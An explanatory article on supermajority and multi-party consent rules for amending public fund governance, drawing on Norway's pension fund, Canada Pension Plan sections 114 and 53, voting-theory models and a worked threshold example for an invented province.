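# Supermajority and multi-party consent rules for changing how a public fund is governed

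## What these rules protect, and against whom

A public fund is a pool of investments that a government owns, or holds for a group such as future pensioners, and intends to keep for longer than any one parliament lasts. Norway's Government Pension Fund Global, the largest state-owned fund in the world, holds the country's petroleum revenue. Botswana's Pula Fund holds part of that country's income from diamonds, and the fund behind the Canada Pension Plan holds the contributions of workers and their employers. A legislature can ordinarily change the rules of such a fund by simple majority, as it would any other law. For some funds, a change requires a larger share of the votes, the agreement of several governments, or both. The founders of those funds wanted to keep a temporary majority away from money meant partly for people who cannot yet vote. These requirements also obstruct a majority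 that has a good reason to change the fund.

### Who normally decides

A legislature, a minister, a board and a manager usually share the decisions about a fund. The Santiago Principles, a voluntary code that a group of state-owned funds drew up in 2008, describe the usual split. *Implementing the Santiago Principles* (2016), a report by the funds' international forum, the IFSWF, explains that the owner sets the objectives, appoints the governing body by a clear procedure and oversees the results. The governing body acts in the fund's best interests, and the managers under it carry out the strategy independently of the owner.

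Norway's fund has a short chain of authority. Under the Norwegian government's *Act relating to the Government Pension Fund* (2020), the state owns the fund, the Ministry of Finance is responsible for managing it, and the money is held in an account at Norges Bank, the central bank. The ministry writes a mandate setting out what the bank must aim for and may do, and the bank makes the investment decisions under it. The ministry's *Governance model* explains that decisions that matter to the fund's level of risk go to the Storting, the parliament, before the ministry carries them out, and that the mandate stays fairly general and leaves the detail to the bank's internal rules.

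Canada's *Canada Pension Plan Investment Board Act* (1997) puts a separate board of twelve directors in charge of the corporation that invests the pension money. The directors set the investment policies. The federal cabinet appoints them on the finance minister's recommendation, after the minister has consulted the provinces, and can remove them only for cause. Members of parliament and government employees cannot serve on the board.

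Some funds started with a much weaker legal basis. According to the IFSWF, a presidential decree created Azerbaijan's State Oil Fund in 1999, so a later president could presumably rewrite that decree alone.

### Five things a rule can lock

Calling a fund "protected" is imprecise, because a rule can protect any of five things and protecting one does not protect the others.

1. The principal, which is the part of the capital that the manager may invest but nobody may spend.
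2. The yearly withdrawal, or how much the government may take for its budget. In Norway, as a Norwegian Ministry of Finance white paper on the year 2016 puts it, spending should over time follow the fund's expected real return. That is a policy guideline. The Act requires a resolution of the Storting before any capital goes into the budget, but names no percentage.
3. The mandate: the aim, the permitted assets, the limits on risk and any ethical exclusions.
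4. The choice of manager, including who may dismiss the manager and on what grounds.
5. The rule for changing the rules.

In an invented province, Varland, a public fund holds 100 billion crowns and earns 5 per cent a year while prices rise by 3 per cent. The constitution forbids anyone to spend the 100 billion and leaves the fund's other rules to ordinary law. A new government that wants the money can spend the whole return, 5 billion a year. After twenty years the accounts will still show 100 billion, but that will buy only what 55 billion bought at the start. The government can also rewrite the mandate so that the manager must lend 40 billion to the state railway at 1 per cent. The loan counts as an investment, not as spending the principal, though the railway may never repay it. Or the government can replace the board with directors who will choose to make the same loan. If a simple majority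 can amend the clause protecting the principal, the government can change it and spend the 100 billion directly.

Protecting different rules only leaves a different weakness. Suppose Varland protects the fund's mandate and board but leaves the withdrawal unprotected. A government that takes 15 billion at the end of every year will empty it in the ninth year, even if the fund is managed very well.

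Real funds have gaps of this kind. The constitution of the State of Alaska (1956), as amended in 1976, reserves the principal of the Alaska Permanent Fund for income-producing investments but leaves the choice of qualifying investments and the use of the income to ordinary law. Varland could lock all five things at once, which would make its fund very hard to raid but would also make any flaws in the fund very hard to fix.

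### The ordinary case, and ways of departing from it

A statute usually governs the fund, and a simple majority can amend it. An Alaskan bill needs a majority of the members of each house, or 21 of 40 representatives and 11 of 20 senators. Norway's fund law is also an ordinary statute, and its footnotes list seven amending acts between 2006 and 2019. The Norwegian mandate ranks below the statute, because the Act lets the ministry set the provisions under which Norges Bank invests.

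Entrenchment means making a rule harder to change than an ordinary law. One way to do it is to raise the threshold, the share of votes or consents that a proposal needs to pass. A legislative supermajority is any threshold above half. In a house of 100 members, two-thirds means 67 votes and three-quarters means 75. The blocking minority, the smallest group whose refusal stops a change, is 34 members under the two-thirds rule and 26 under the three-quarters rule. If the threshold is a share of all members rather than of votes cast, an absent member counts as a no. In many legal systems a legislature can repeal an ordinary statute by simple majority even if the statute itself requires two-thirds, so a supermajority rule that is meant to last usually needs to be in the constitution.

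A rule written into the constitution can be changed only by constitutional amendment. In Alaska, an amendment needs two-thirds of each house and then a majority of the votes cast on the proposal at the next general election. The legislature therefore needs the voters' consent, and no legislative majority can waive the wait for the election.

Under a consent rule, a change takes effect only if separate bodies each agree, so a government cannot make the change alone, however large its majority in its own parliament. The Government of Canada's *Canada Pension Plan* (1985), for instance, requires major changes to have the consent of two-thirds of the provinces, which must also hold two-thirds of the population.

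The consenting body may also be outside the state or country, such as a foreign government or an international lender. Alaska claims such a veto over federal law. Under its constitution, a federal statute that affects the state's interest under its act of admission to the Union is ineffective against that interest unless the state's voters or two-thirds of each house of its legislature approve. An outside veto is effective only to the extent that someone can enforce it, and a federal court might reject Alaska's.

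All these rules need a default for when the required agreement is not reached. Usually the old rule stands. In Canada, a major amendment to the pension plan passed by Parliament has no force until enough provinces consent. When a Canadian director's term runs out and the cabinet names no successor, the old director stays on. But a default can also favour the people who want the money. If the Alaskan legislature passes no law about the Permanent Fund's income, the constitution sends that income to the general fund, where the state can spend it. The Norwegian Act includes an unusually explicit exception for when consent would take too long. It forbids the government to finance its budget by borrowing while the fund still has capital, but in special circumstances it lets the cabinet borrow for an interim period if there is not time to obtain the Storting's consent.

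### Capture and correction

Capture occurs when a faction, government or manager uses the fund for its own ends, against the beneficiaries' interests. Correction is a change that repairs a real failure in the fund's rules or management. Entrenchment is meant to stop capture, not correction.

The two can be identical on paper, though. Suppose Varland's parliament votes on whether to dismiss the fund's board, either because the directors refused to lend to the railway or because they hid ten years of losses. The resolution has the same wording in both cases, and under a two-thirds rule it needs the same 67 votes. It passes if enough members support it, whatever their reasons and whether or not they are right.

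Supermajority support is often some evidence that a change repairs a real failure, because such a failure ought to convince people in several parties, whereas a raid on the fund tends to benefit one. This reasoning fails in two fairly common situations. A raid that benefits today's voters at the expense of later ones may be popular in every party, and a faction that profits from a failure may hold just enough seats to block the repair. High thresholds also entrench whatever arrangement existed when they were adopted, so they protect any faction that had already captured the fund.

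Norway had a dispute of this kind in November 2025. Its 2004 ethical guidelines barred the fund from investing in companies involved in grave violations of ethical norms. An independent Council on Ethics recommended exclusions, and the central bank's board decided on them. In August 2025 the fund sold its shares in Caterpillar because Israeli authorities had used the company's bulldozers in the Palestinian territories, and the US State Department objected. On 4 November the minority Labour government proposed suspending the exclusions while a commission reviewed the rules. The Storting agreed the same day, according to HotNews.ro's *Mutare șoc a Norvegiei, care suspendă regulile de investiții etice ale fondului*, which relayed a Reuters report. Conservatives who backed the proposal questioned the haste, since such a change would normally take months or years. Within three days of the vote,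 the Norwegian Ministry of Finance had changed the management mandate and issued temporary guidelines, according to its *The Government Follows Up on the Parliament’s Decision Regarding the Ethical Framework* (2025).

Finance minister Jens Stoltenberg presented the suspension as a correction. In a speech quoted in European Pensions' *Norway's parliament votes to suspend ethical guidelines for GPFG*, he pointed out that seven companies made up 16 per cent of the fund's shareholdings. Under the existing guidelines, the fund might have to sell its shares in the world's largest companies and cease to be a broad index fund, which could raise its risk or lower its expected return. Ingrid Fiskaa of the Socialist Left Party saw the suspension as closer to capture by a foreign government. Business Standard's *Norway halts ethical divestment rules for $2.1 trn sovereign wealth fund* reports her saying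 that the members who voted for it were acting out of fear of Donald Trump's reactions. MyJoyOnline's *Norway's wealth fund set to overhaul ethical rules after US scrutiny* later noted that the government denied this. Both accounts could be partly true, since a government can have a sound financial reason for a vote and also fear the political consequences of voting the other way.

European Pensions gives the result as 85 to 17, or five-sixths of the votes cast, so the suspension would have passed under a rule requiring two-thirds or three-quarters of votes cast. Under a rule requiring two-thirds of all 169 members of the Storting, it would have needed 113 votes and failed on that day's attendance, although many of the absent members might have turned up had their votes mattered. If Fiskaa was right, a threshold based on votes cast would have failed to stop a capture, but if Stoltenberg was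 right, one based on all members might have blocked an urgent repair. Choosing the better rule would therefore have required settling the same question the Storting was voting on.

A majority can still change the mandate. In October 2026 the commission recommended that the fund be allowed once again to buy shares in large Western defence companies that help make nuclear weapons. HotNews.ro's *Norvegia pregătește schimbări majore pentru fondul său suveran* reported that the minority government would have enough support in parliament to pass the proposal if it adopted it.

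Under an AI manager, an AI system would decide what to buy and sell, while people would keep the power to write the mandate and replace the system. Funds already use AI systems for parts of this work. Canadian law limits further delegation by requiring directors to be natural persons and barring them from delegating the setting of investment policies, though the Act places no such condition on the investment managers whom the board's committee engages. An AI manager makes it harder to prevent capture while still allowing correction, partly because a system that trades all day can lose heavily in a week, while a parliament needs months to agree on a response. Legislators would also find it harder to tell whether anything had gone wrong. An odd-looking portfolio may reflect a good strategy or a malfunction, and the people who urge legislators to replace the system may want to repair the fund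 or may want a system that will lend to the railway. The fault may also lie in the mandate. If it sets the wrong target, a more capable manager will pursue that target more thoroughly, and replacing the manager achieves little unless parliament can change the mandate too. If the founders had locked both the mandate and the choice of manager, correcting the problem might take two supermajorities, and under the usual default the system would keep investing in the meantime.

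## How a higher threshold affects good and bad changes

The founders of a fund choose its threshold before they know which proposals it will face. In *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of their book *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock analyze this kind of choice by adding two costs. They imagine a member of a group deciding in advance how many members must agree before the group acts. If only a few must agree, they will often decide against her interest, and Buchanan and Tullock call the resulting losses external costs. These fall as the required number rises and reach zero at unanimity, because she can then veto anything that would hurt her. The second cost is the time and effort needed to reach agreement. It rises with the number who must agree, very steeply near unanimity, when each remaining member can hold out for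 concessions. She should choose the threshold that minimizes the sum of the two costs.

Buchanan and Tullock's example of too low a threshold is a town where any resident may order street repairs and the property tax pays for them. Each resident weighs the full benefit of a smooth street against a small part of its cost, so the town spends too much on streets. A fund from which any single party could draw would presumably run out of money for the same reason. When the threshold is too high, a group can fail to reach worthwhile agreements. Buchanan and Tullock count these losses as decision-making costs, which include a correction that fails by one vote. Without decision-making costs, they conclude in the chapter *The Rule of Unanimity*, a rational person would always want unanimity.

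Buchanan and Tullock saw little reason to prefer a threshold of 51 per cent to one of 49, since neither cost obviously jumps at the halfway mark. They recommend a stricter rule where a decision could amount to confiscation, and a fund that holds people's pension contributions seems a fair example. A laxer rule will do where the law already requires decisions to treat everyone alike. If a fund must pay every member the same amount, a majority cannot easily use it to take from the rest, so a high threshold matters less.

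Buchanan and Tullock assume that a member cannot tell which side of future votes she will be on, so she has no reason to favour a rule that suits one group. They accept that their analysis does not hold where people can predict permanent coalitions. The assumption fits a pension fund badly, because a contributor aged sixty can predict fairly well how she would vote on higher pensions now and higher contributions later.

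### A worked example

Suppose Varland gives decisions about its fund to a council of nine parties with one vote each. The parties can tell good proposals from bad ones, but not very well. Each independently backs a needed correction with probability 0.7 and a harmful change with probability 0.4.

| Votes needed | Correction passes | Harmful change passes | How many times likelier a correction is to get exactly this many votes |
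|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 97% | 52% | 0.29 |
| 5 | 90% | 27% | 1.03 |
| 6 | 73% | 10% | 3.6 |
| 7 | 46% | 2.5% | 12.6 |
| 8 | 20% | 0.4% | 44 |
| 9 | 4% | 0.03% | 154 |

Raising the threshold from five votes to six blocks nearly two-thirds of the harmful changes that would have passed, but fewer than a fifth of the corrections. Raising it from six to seven is a worse trade-off, because it lowers the chance that a harmful change passes by about 7 percentage points and the chance that a correction passes by 27.

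The best threshold depends on the losses from passing harmful changes and from blocking corrections. H is the loss Varland would expect in an average year if every harmful change passed, and C is the loss it would expect if every correction failed. At a threshold of k votes, the expected yearly loss is H times the chance that a harmful change gets at least k votes, plus C times the chance that a correction gets fewer than k.

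Now lower the threshold from k + 1 to k. The only proposals whose fate changes are those with exactly k supporters. Letting them through is worthwhile if the corrections among them are worth more than the harmful changes cost, which is to say if

C × 0.7^k × 0.3^(9−k) > H × 0.4^k × 0.6^(9−k).

The number of ways to pick k parties out of nine is the same on both sides and cancels. Rearranging gives

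(0.7/0.4)^k × (0.3/0.6)^(9−k) > H/C.

The left side, shown in the last column of the table, grows by a factor of 3.5 with each extra vote. The best threshold is the lowest k at which it exceeds H/C.

Suppose a raid would cost Varland 40 billion crowns and someone proposes one every twenty years on average, so H is 2 billion a year. Every five years the fund develops a fault that would cost 10 billion if nobody repaired it, so C is also 2 billion a year. The ratio is 1 and the best threshold is five votes, even though a raid does four times as much damage as a fault. If a fault cost only 1 billion, the ratio would be 10 and the best threshold seven. If a fault cost 10 billion and a raid only 4 billion, the ratio would be 0.1 and the best threshold four, which is less than half. A two-thirds rule, or six votes, is best when the ratio is between about 1 and 3.6.

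Choosing a slightly wrong threshold may not matter much. At a ratio of 1, the five-vote rule costs Varland 0.73 billion a year and the six-vote rule costs 0.74 billion. The difference is larger at a ratio of 10, where the five-vote rule costs 0.55 billion and the seven-vote rule costs 0.16 billion.

With a threshold below half, opposing groups could repeatedly pass and repeal the same change, which the formula does not account for. Four of the nine parties could pass a change, the other five could repeal it the next day, and the four could then pass it again. *Choosing How to Choose* (Barberà and Jackson, 2000) describes this cycle and notes that it does not arise where a decision is irreversible or where nobody may put the reverse proposal to a vote. This is one reason to consider different thresholds for stopping a manager and for extending its powers.

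### The case for simple majority, and for less

The political scientist Douglas Rae argued that simple majority is the best rule for a person who does not know how she will vote on future questions and wants the group to side with her as often as possible. Taylor (1969) proved this mathematically in *Proof of a theorem on majority rule*. Barberà and Jackson give a short version of the reasoning. If six of nine members want a change, adopting it satisfies six people and refusing it satisfies three. Siding with the larger group satisfies the most people in every vote, so it must also do so on average, and any other rule sometimes sides with the smaller group.

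This argument counts all disappointments equally, whether the group does something a member opposes or fails to do something she wants. It also takes members' preferences as given, so a member who votes for a raid and gets one counts as satisfied. The nine-party example instead measures how well the council decides. The two approaches give the same threshold at a ratio of 1 only because 0.7 and 0.4 lie roughly evenly on either side of a half. If the parties were easier to persuade, and backed corrections with probability 0.9 and harmful changes with probability 0.6, the best threshold at the same ratio would be seven.

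In Aghion, Alesina and Trebbi (2002), in *Endogenous Political Institutions*, the leader who proposes the changes may be a thief. A good leader proposes a reform that benefits people on average but hurts some of them. A bad one takes part of their wealth. The founders must choose M, the share of the population that can block either kind of leader, before they know which kind they will get or who will lose from the reform. Aghion and colleagues call M the leader's insulation, since a leader whom only a large share can block is hard to stop. A proposal passes with the support of 1 − M, so an M below one-half means a supermajority rule. They find that the best value is

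M = 1/2 − 2Ab(1 − p) / (p l² γ),

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. Here p is the chance that the leader is good, b the share of wealth that a bad leader would take, and γ the size of the reform's benefits. The letter l measures how widely those benefits differ between people, and A how far opinion may shift after the leader takes office.

When b and A are 0.5, l is 1 and γ is 2, a proposal should need about 53 per cent support if one leader in ten is bad, two-thirds if four in ten are bad, three-quarters if half are bad, and everyone's consent if two in three are bad. If no leader is bad, the required share of support, M, is one-half, which matches Rae's answer for essentially the same reason.

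The model implies that people who dislike risk should want a stricter threshold even if no leader ever steals, because it treats the existing arrangement as safe and reform as a gamble. Aghion and colleagues note in a footnote that the effect reverses when a reform removes a risk, as unemployment insurance does. Replacing a manager who is losing money is surely such a reform. A high threshold chosen because change is dangerous is therefore sensible in quiet years, but it may be the wrong choice when the danger comes from the current manager.

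Two other results are less intuitive. When more people hold views at both extremes, the best threshold falls if people are indifferent to risk, because determined opponents would otherwise block too many good reforms. It rises if people strongly fear risk, because anyone might turn out to be among the big losers. A government that can compensate losers cheaply can also use a stricter threshold, because it can win over some of the people who would have blocked the reform.

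### Votes that are less independent than they look

The nine-party figures assume that each party judges independently, but real parties may read the same consultant's report or fear the same voters. Suppose that on half of all proposals the nine parties follow a common cue and vote together, backing a correction 70 per cent of the time and a harmful change 40 per cent of the time. On the other half they vote independently. Raising the threshold from five votes to seven then lowers the harmful change's chance of passing from 33 per cent to 21, compared with a fall from 27 to 2.5 when all votes are independent. Even a unanimity rule leaves the chance at 20 per cent, because all nine parties still back 40 per cent of the harmful changes on which they follow the common cue.

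A unanimous vote also becomes poor evidence that a proposal is a correction. A vote of nine to nothing favours that view by less than 2 to 1, while a vote of eight to one still favours it by 44 to 1, since only parties that voted independently could have split that way. Picking the lowest k that passes the test can then lead to a bad choice. At a ratio of 10, the seven-vote rule would cost Varland about 0.51 billion a year, while a ban on all changes would cost 0.2 billion because nothing would ever be corrected. At a ratio of 1, a five-vote rule would still be much better than a ban.

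This is a fair argument for forbidding some things outright, such as spending the principal, if everyone is likely to be tempted at once. But the argument depends on what the voters know. *Mechanisms for the Control of Fiscal Deficits* models a government with an incentive to overspend and groups of voters who know how badly the country needs the spending. Under certain conditions in that model, a rule that lets a supermajority in parliament approve a deficit does better than either a strict rule or no rule. The general case for simple majority is also weaker when voters' preferences are correlated. Schmitz and Tröger (2010) show in *The (Sub-)Optimality of the Majority Rule* that some other rule can then be better for every voter.

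A captor with several votes does more damage than a common cue. Suppose a captor controls three of the nine parties and makes them support every raid but lets them vote freely on corrections. Under the five-vote rule, a raid needs only two of the other six parties and passes 77 per cent of the time. Under the seven-vote rule, it needs four of them and passes 18 per cent of the time. At a ratio of 1, the best threshold rises from five votes to seven, so founders who fear such a captor have good reason to set a higher threshold.

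But the captor may also profit from the fault that a correction would fix. If its three parties vote against every correction, a correction passes 42 per cent of the time under the five-vote rule and 12 per cent under the six-vote rule. Under the seven-vote rule it never passes, because the six free parties are one vote short. The founders cannot know whether their successors will face a captor that wants to make a change or one that wants to block it.

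A rejected proposal can also be put to a vote again. If the council votes on the same raid every year and the votes are independent, the seven-vote rule has a 97.5 per cent chance of stopping it in any one year, but a 22 per cent chance of letting it through at least once in ten years. Under the five-vote rule, the ten-year chance is 95 per cent. Repeated votes also help corrections pass. Under the seven-vote rule, a correction needs a little over two attempts on average and hardly ever fails ten times in a row. With ten attempts and a ratio of 1, the best threshold rises from five votes to eight, provided that delay does no harm.

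Delay is often harmful. Under the eight-vote rule, a correction takes about five attempts on average, or five years if the council votes annually. Varland could tolerate that for an outdated reporting rule, but hardly for a manager who loses a tenth of the capital every year. The estimate also treats each vote as independent, which is optimistic because parties don't form their opinions anew each year. If the same six parties want a correction every year, a seven-vote rule will block it every year. A raid needs to succeed only once, because the fund seldom recovers money that a government has spent.

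### Who gains when nothing changes

Any supermajority rule gives an advantage to the side that wants no change. Michael Rappaport, a law professor who defends such rules, discusses this complaint in Law & Liberty's *More on Supermajority Rules*. The formal version of the complaint is May's theorem, under which only majority rule satisfies four conditions on group decisions. Supermajority rules meet the anonymity condition, which requires treating every voter identically, but not the neutrality condition, which requires treating both outcomes identically.

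Neutrality between the two outcomes is not obviously the right goal for a fund. With a ratio of 10, it would cost Varland about 0.4 billion a year. The more serious complaint is about the people who lose under the existing arrangement.

McGann (2004), in *The Tyranny of the Supermajority*, goes further, arguing that majority rule protects the worst-off minority more than any other rule does. A minority that dislikes an outcome can look for allies and overturn it, and the fewer allies it needs, the safer it is. If eight legislators are split into camps of three, three and two, any two camps can pass a change that needs five votes, so both larger camps have reason to court the smallest. If a change needs six votes, the two larger camps must agree, and the smallest camp's votes make no difference. If it needs seven, all three camps must agree, so any camp that benefits from the existing settlement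 can block a change. The higher thresholds therefore protect the smallest camp only if the existing settlement already suits it.

McGann also argues that a supermajority rule protects the wording of a law but not its effect, which can change as courts and ministries reinterpret the law or new technology alters what it permits in practice. Under simple majority, a legislature can pass a new law to undo an interpretation it dislikes, but under a high threshold the interpretation often stands. A mandate that nobody could amend might therefore leave a manager with more freedom than the founders intended.

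The protection McGann describes comes from joining coalitions, but a public fund's future beneficiaries cannot join them because they have no votes to trade. A high threshold helps these beneficiaries only to the extent that a blocking minority of living voters shares their interest, which is a weak guarantee but perhaps better than none.

The political theorist Melissa Schwartzberg suggests protecting the losing side by replacing supermajority rules with long, serious deliberation followed by a simple majority vote, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald opinion column *What if the framers got something critical wrong?* (2023). The losers would then be satisfied enough to accept a decision they still disagree with. The columnist adds that supermajority rules do not distinguish between minorities, and are as likely to strengthen a privileged one as to defend a weak one. The captor with three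 parties is a privileged minority. Deliberation would let that captor argue its case but not block a change. However, deliberation takes time, and a majority determined on a raid could sit through the debate and then vote as it had planned.

Drafters may choose a strict threshold to protect their own interests, so its strictness does not show that they were thinking of future generations. In a model by Aghion and colleagues, when the drafters of a constitution know their own place in society, wealthy drafters who expect the vote to spread to poorer people choose rules that make redistribution easy to block. A minority that expects always to choose the leader instead prefers a leader whom almost nobody can block.

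The best-known defence of supermajorities is that they produce better rules. In *Originalism and the Good Constitution*, McGinnis and Rappaport argue that a constitutional text that had to win a supermajority has special value in a democracy because its support is unusually wide. A reviewer for Law & Liberty explains their reasoning that drafters deliberate more carefully when they know a provision will be hard to repeal and cannot foresee whom it will later favour, so they write something they could live with on either side. The reviewer thinks McGinnis and Rappaport are somewhat too hopeful about this. In *A CRB Discussion on Originalism and the Constitution*, a reply to another critic, the two say they do not believe that whatever a supermajority enacts is good.

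Applied to the nine-party example, their claim is that the threshold changes each party's probability of voting yes. Suppose the sponsors of a correction need seven votes, so they rewrite it until each party backs it with probability 0.8. It then passes 74 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for the original draft. That recovers more than half of what Varland lost by moving from five votes to seven. But the sponsors of a raid have the same incentive. If they share the money out widely enough to raise each party's probability from 0.4 to 0.5, the raid's chance of passing rises from 2.5 per cent to 9 per cent. The defence therefore depends on sponsors winning wider support by improving the proposal rather than by buying it.

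The argument also doesn't cover a fund mandate that a simple majority wrote and a later amendment protected with a two-thirds rule, because that mandate never passed the test that is supposed to make entrenched rules good. McGinnis does not think that every high threshold is set at the right level. In *Protecting the Originalist Constitution* he discusses changing the American amendment procedure, partly to make amendments easier.

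### The threshold for changing the threshold

A vote to change the amendment procedure needs a threshold of its own. Barberà and Jackson ask which voting rules would survive if people could use them to vote on their replacement. They call a rule self-stable if there is no alternative that enough voters prefer to adopt it under the existing rule.

If all voters are equally likely to favour change, simple majority is the only self-stable rule, apart from a technical tie when the number of voters is even. This holds even if they are all very conservative, because each still expects to be in the larger group more often than in the smaller one. The result can change when voters differ. Suppose that, in a society of ten voters, four almost never want change and six almost always do. The four would like a threshold of eight votes and the six a threshold of four. A simple majority of six does not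 last, because the six reformers can vote to lower it to four. A threshold of four does not last either, because the four conservatives can vote to raise it again. Only thresholds of seven and eight are self-stable, because the reformers are too few to lower them. Barberà and Jackson also construct a society of five voters in which no rule is self-stable.

A separate threshold for changing the voting rule can make that rule stable, meaning that voters would not replace it. Simple majority for ordinary business, combined with unanimity for changing that rule, is stable in every society. The common combination of simple majority with a two-thirds rule for amendments is stable if at least a third of the voters do not want to raise the ordinary threshold and at least a third do not want to lower it. It fails in a society of sixteen where eleven reformers want to lower the threshold to six, because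 eleven is just over two-thirds of the voters and therefore enough to pass the change.

California made it easier to change the threshold for approving school bonds than to approve a bond, which was the wrong way round. Until 2000, school bond and tax measures needed two-thirds of the votes cast, but a ballot proposition could change that requirement by simple majority. That year, Proposition 39 lowered the requirement to 55 per cent. It passed with 53.4 per cent, too little to approve a school bond under either the old requirement or the new one.

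So the threshold for amending a voting rule should be at least as high as the one the rule itself sets. Whether it should be higher is less clear. If seven votes are enough both to act under the rule and to amend it, seven parties can lower the threshold to five, and smaller coalitions can then use the lower threshold long after the seven no longer agree. Requiring unanimity for amendments would prevent this, but it would protect a badly chosen threshold just as well, and a captor who controlled a single party could keep that threshold in place forever. Barberà and Jackson say that they are explaining which rules last, not which are good.

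Barberà and Jackson also show that the timing of a vote on the threshold matters. Suppose Varland's manager is failing and six of the nine parties want to replace it, but replacing the manager and changing the threshold each take seven votes. The six would gladly lower the threshold to six. The three who oppose the replacement have every reason to block that change too, and enough votes to do so. In their model, a vote on the rules makes a difference only while the voters do not yet know which side they will take on the question itself. Varland would therefore have to decide how many votes it takes to dismiss a failing manager while the manager was still doing well.

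## Canada: consent of two-thirds of the provinces

The federal government and the provinces set up the Canada Pension Plan in 1966, and neither can change its main terms alone. Parliament passes a change by simple majority, but the change takes effect only after two-thirds of the provinces, representing two-thirds of the population, have agreed to it. Because Canada counts population as well as provinces, unlike Varland's nine-party council, where every party had one vote, Ontario can stop a change that every other province supports.

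### What section 114 covers

The consent rule is in section 114 of the plan's statute. In the Government of Canada's current text, it applies to any federal law that alters one of six things:

- the general level of benefits
- the classes of benefits
- the contribution rates for employees, employers and the self-employed
- the formulae for calculating contributions and benefits
- the management or operation of the plan's accounts
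- the Canada Pension Plan Investment Board Act

The last item puts the core of the fund's mandate under the rule, because the Investment Board Act sets the aim of earning the highest return without undue risk of loss. A federal government that wanted the board to put jobs or housing ahead of returns would have to amend that Act and then get the consent of two-thirds of the provinces.

A protected change goes through Parliament like any other bill. Section 114 makes provincial consent a term of the new law, even if the law doesn't mention it. Each provincial cabinet then decides whether to consent, without needing a vote in its legislature. Once enough provinces have agreed, the federal cabinet sets the date the change takes effect. Section 114 sets no deadline for the provinces, so a law that Parliament has passed can wait for years while the old rule stays in force. The federal cabinet could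 also block the change by declining to set a date.

To change benefit levels or contribution rates, the government must also lay a notice before Parliament, and the change cannot take effect until 1 January of the third year after the year of the notice. After a notice in 2026, the earliest possible date is 1 January 2029. This delay presumably gives workers and employers time to prepare. It does not apply to amendments of the Investment Board Act, so Parliament and the provinces could rewrite the board's mandate in a few weeks if they agreed.

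Section 114 also covers laws that alter any of the six things indirectly. An official explained this to a committee examining a bill that touched on privacy law (transcript on openparliament.ca). That part of the bill needed the provinces' consent because it would affect the investment board's legislation, and a clause in the bill restated the requirement.

The reach of "indirectly" is less clear. Until 2005 the Income Tax Act imposed a penalty tax on certain investors that kept more than about 30 per cent of their property abroad, and the Investment Board Act required the board to respect the same limit. Parliament repealed the tax rule in June 2005. John Butler, the board's general counsel, told a parliamentary committee in 2009 that the clause in the board's Act had been meaningless since the repeal. Parliament had thus removed a limit on the fund by amending a tax statute that section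 114 does not name. A court might hold that such a repeal needs the provinces' consent, but drafters who want to protect a limit would do better to write it out in full in the protected Act.

Section 114 does not cover the appointment of the investment board's directors, so the federal cabinet only has to consult the provinces. The Investment Board Act limits each term to three years and calls for staggered terms, so that no more than half end in any one year. If four end each year, a federal government could fill eight of the twelve seats within two years with people who interpret the same mandate very differently from their predecessors. The gap also makes some problems easier to correct, because the cabinet can remove a director for cause, and the directors can presumably replace a failing investment manager, without waiting for any province.

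### Section 53 and the vote of Quebec

The federal cabinet can also make regulations about what the board may invest in. Under section 53 of the Investment Board Act, a regulation takes effect only after two-thirds of the "participating provinces", with two-thirds of their population, have approved it. Each province's finance minister gives this approval, whereas section 114 requires the consent of the whole provincial cabinet. Without section 53, a federal cabinet could get around section 114 by regulation, for instance by forbidding the board to hold foreign shares.

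Governments routinely collected the provinces' approval before the federal cabinet made a regulation. When they did so for a change in 2007, the lawyers for a parliamentary committee concluded that the practice did not comply with section 53. Butler was testifying about an amendment to fix this problem, which lets provinces approve a draft in advance as long as the final version is substantially the same.

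For investment regulations, the Canadian rule requires the consent of six of nine provinces, though people often describe it as "seven of ten." Quebec is not counted because section 53 leaves out any province with a comprehensive pension plan of its own, and the Government of Canada's *Prescribed Province Pension Regulations* name Quebec as one. Workers in Quebec mostly do not contribute to the federal plan.

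Section 114 uses the term "included provinces" instead. A province with its own plan is included only while it has a certain agreement with Ottawa in force. In the Government of Canada's text of section 4, this agreement puts federal employees who work in the province under the provincial plan. Quebec's say over the Canada Pension Plan therefore depends on an agreement about the pensions of federal employees in Quebec. Butler testified that Quebec counts under section 114 but not under section 53. Quebec also takes part in decisions about the plan, according to Employment and Social Development Canada's *Canada Pension Plan Annual Report 2022–2023* (2023).

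Officials sometimes confuse the participating provinces with the included provinces. One told the parliamentary committee on relations with China that changing either the legislation or the regulations takes two-thirds of the participating provinces, according to openparliament.ca. That is right for the regulations, but changing the legislation takes two-thirds of the included provinces. If Quebec's agreement ever lapsed, both would require six of nine provinces.

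### Who can block a change

The following shares use rounded mid-2025 population estimates. The law uses the Chief Statistician's estimate for 1 June of the relevant year, which would differ slightly.

| Province | Population (millions) | Share under section 114 | Share under section 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ontario | 16.3 | 39.2% | 50.1% |
| Quebec | 9.1 | 21.8% | not counted |
| British Columbia | 5.7 | 13.7% | 17.6% |
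| Alberta | 5.0 | 12.1% | 15.5% |
| Manitoba | 1.5 | 3.6% | 4.6% |
| Saskatchewan | 1.3 | 3.1% | 3.9% |
| Nova Scotia | 1.1 | 2.6% | 3.4% |
| New Brunswick | 0.9 | 2.1% | 2.7% |
| Newfoundland and Labrador | 0.5 | 1.3% | 1.7% |
| Prince Edward Island | 0.2 | 0.4% | 0.6% |

Ontario alone can block a change under either section. Under section 114, the other nine provinces have only 61 per cent of the population, which is less than the required two-thirds. Under section 53, the others have only half.

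No other province has a veto. Under section 114, Quebec can block a change together with either British Columbia or Alberta, though with Alberta the margin is only about half a percentage point. Otherwise, any four provinces can block a change, because the remaining six are fewer than two-thirds of the ten. The four Atlantic provinces, with about 6.5 per cent of the population between them, can therefore stop a change that the rest of the country wants.

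British Columbia and Alberta together have almost exactly a third of the population counted under section 53. On these figures, they fall just short of being able to block a change and would need one more province, even one as small as Prince Edward Island. A small change in the population estimates could give the two provinces an unintended veto.

The population test makes the rule much stricter than "two-thirds of the provinces" suggests. It gives Ontario a veto, and as with a veto for one member of Varland's council, this could block even an obviously needed correction. A captor would need to control only Ontario's government to block a correction, but would need the federal government, Ontario and six other provinces to carry out a raid. The rule therefore protects the fund much better against a harmful change than against a harmful refusal to change it.

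### When the finance ministers do not agree

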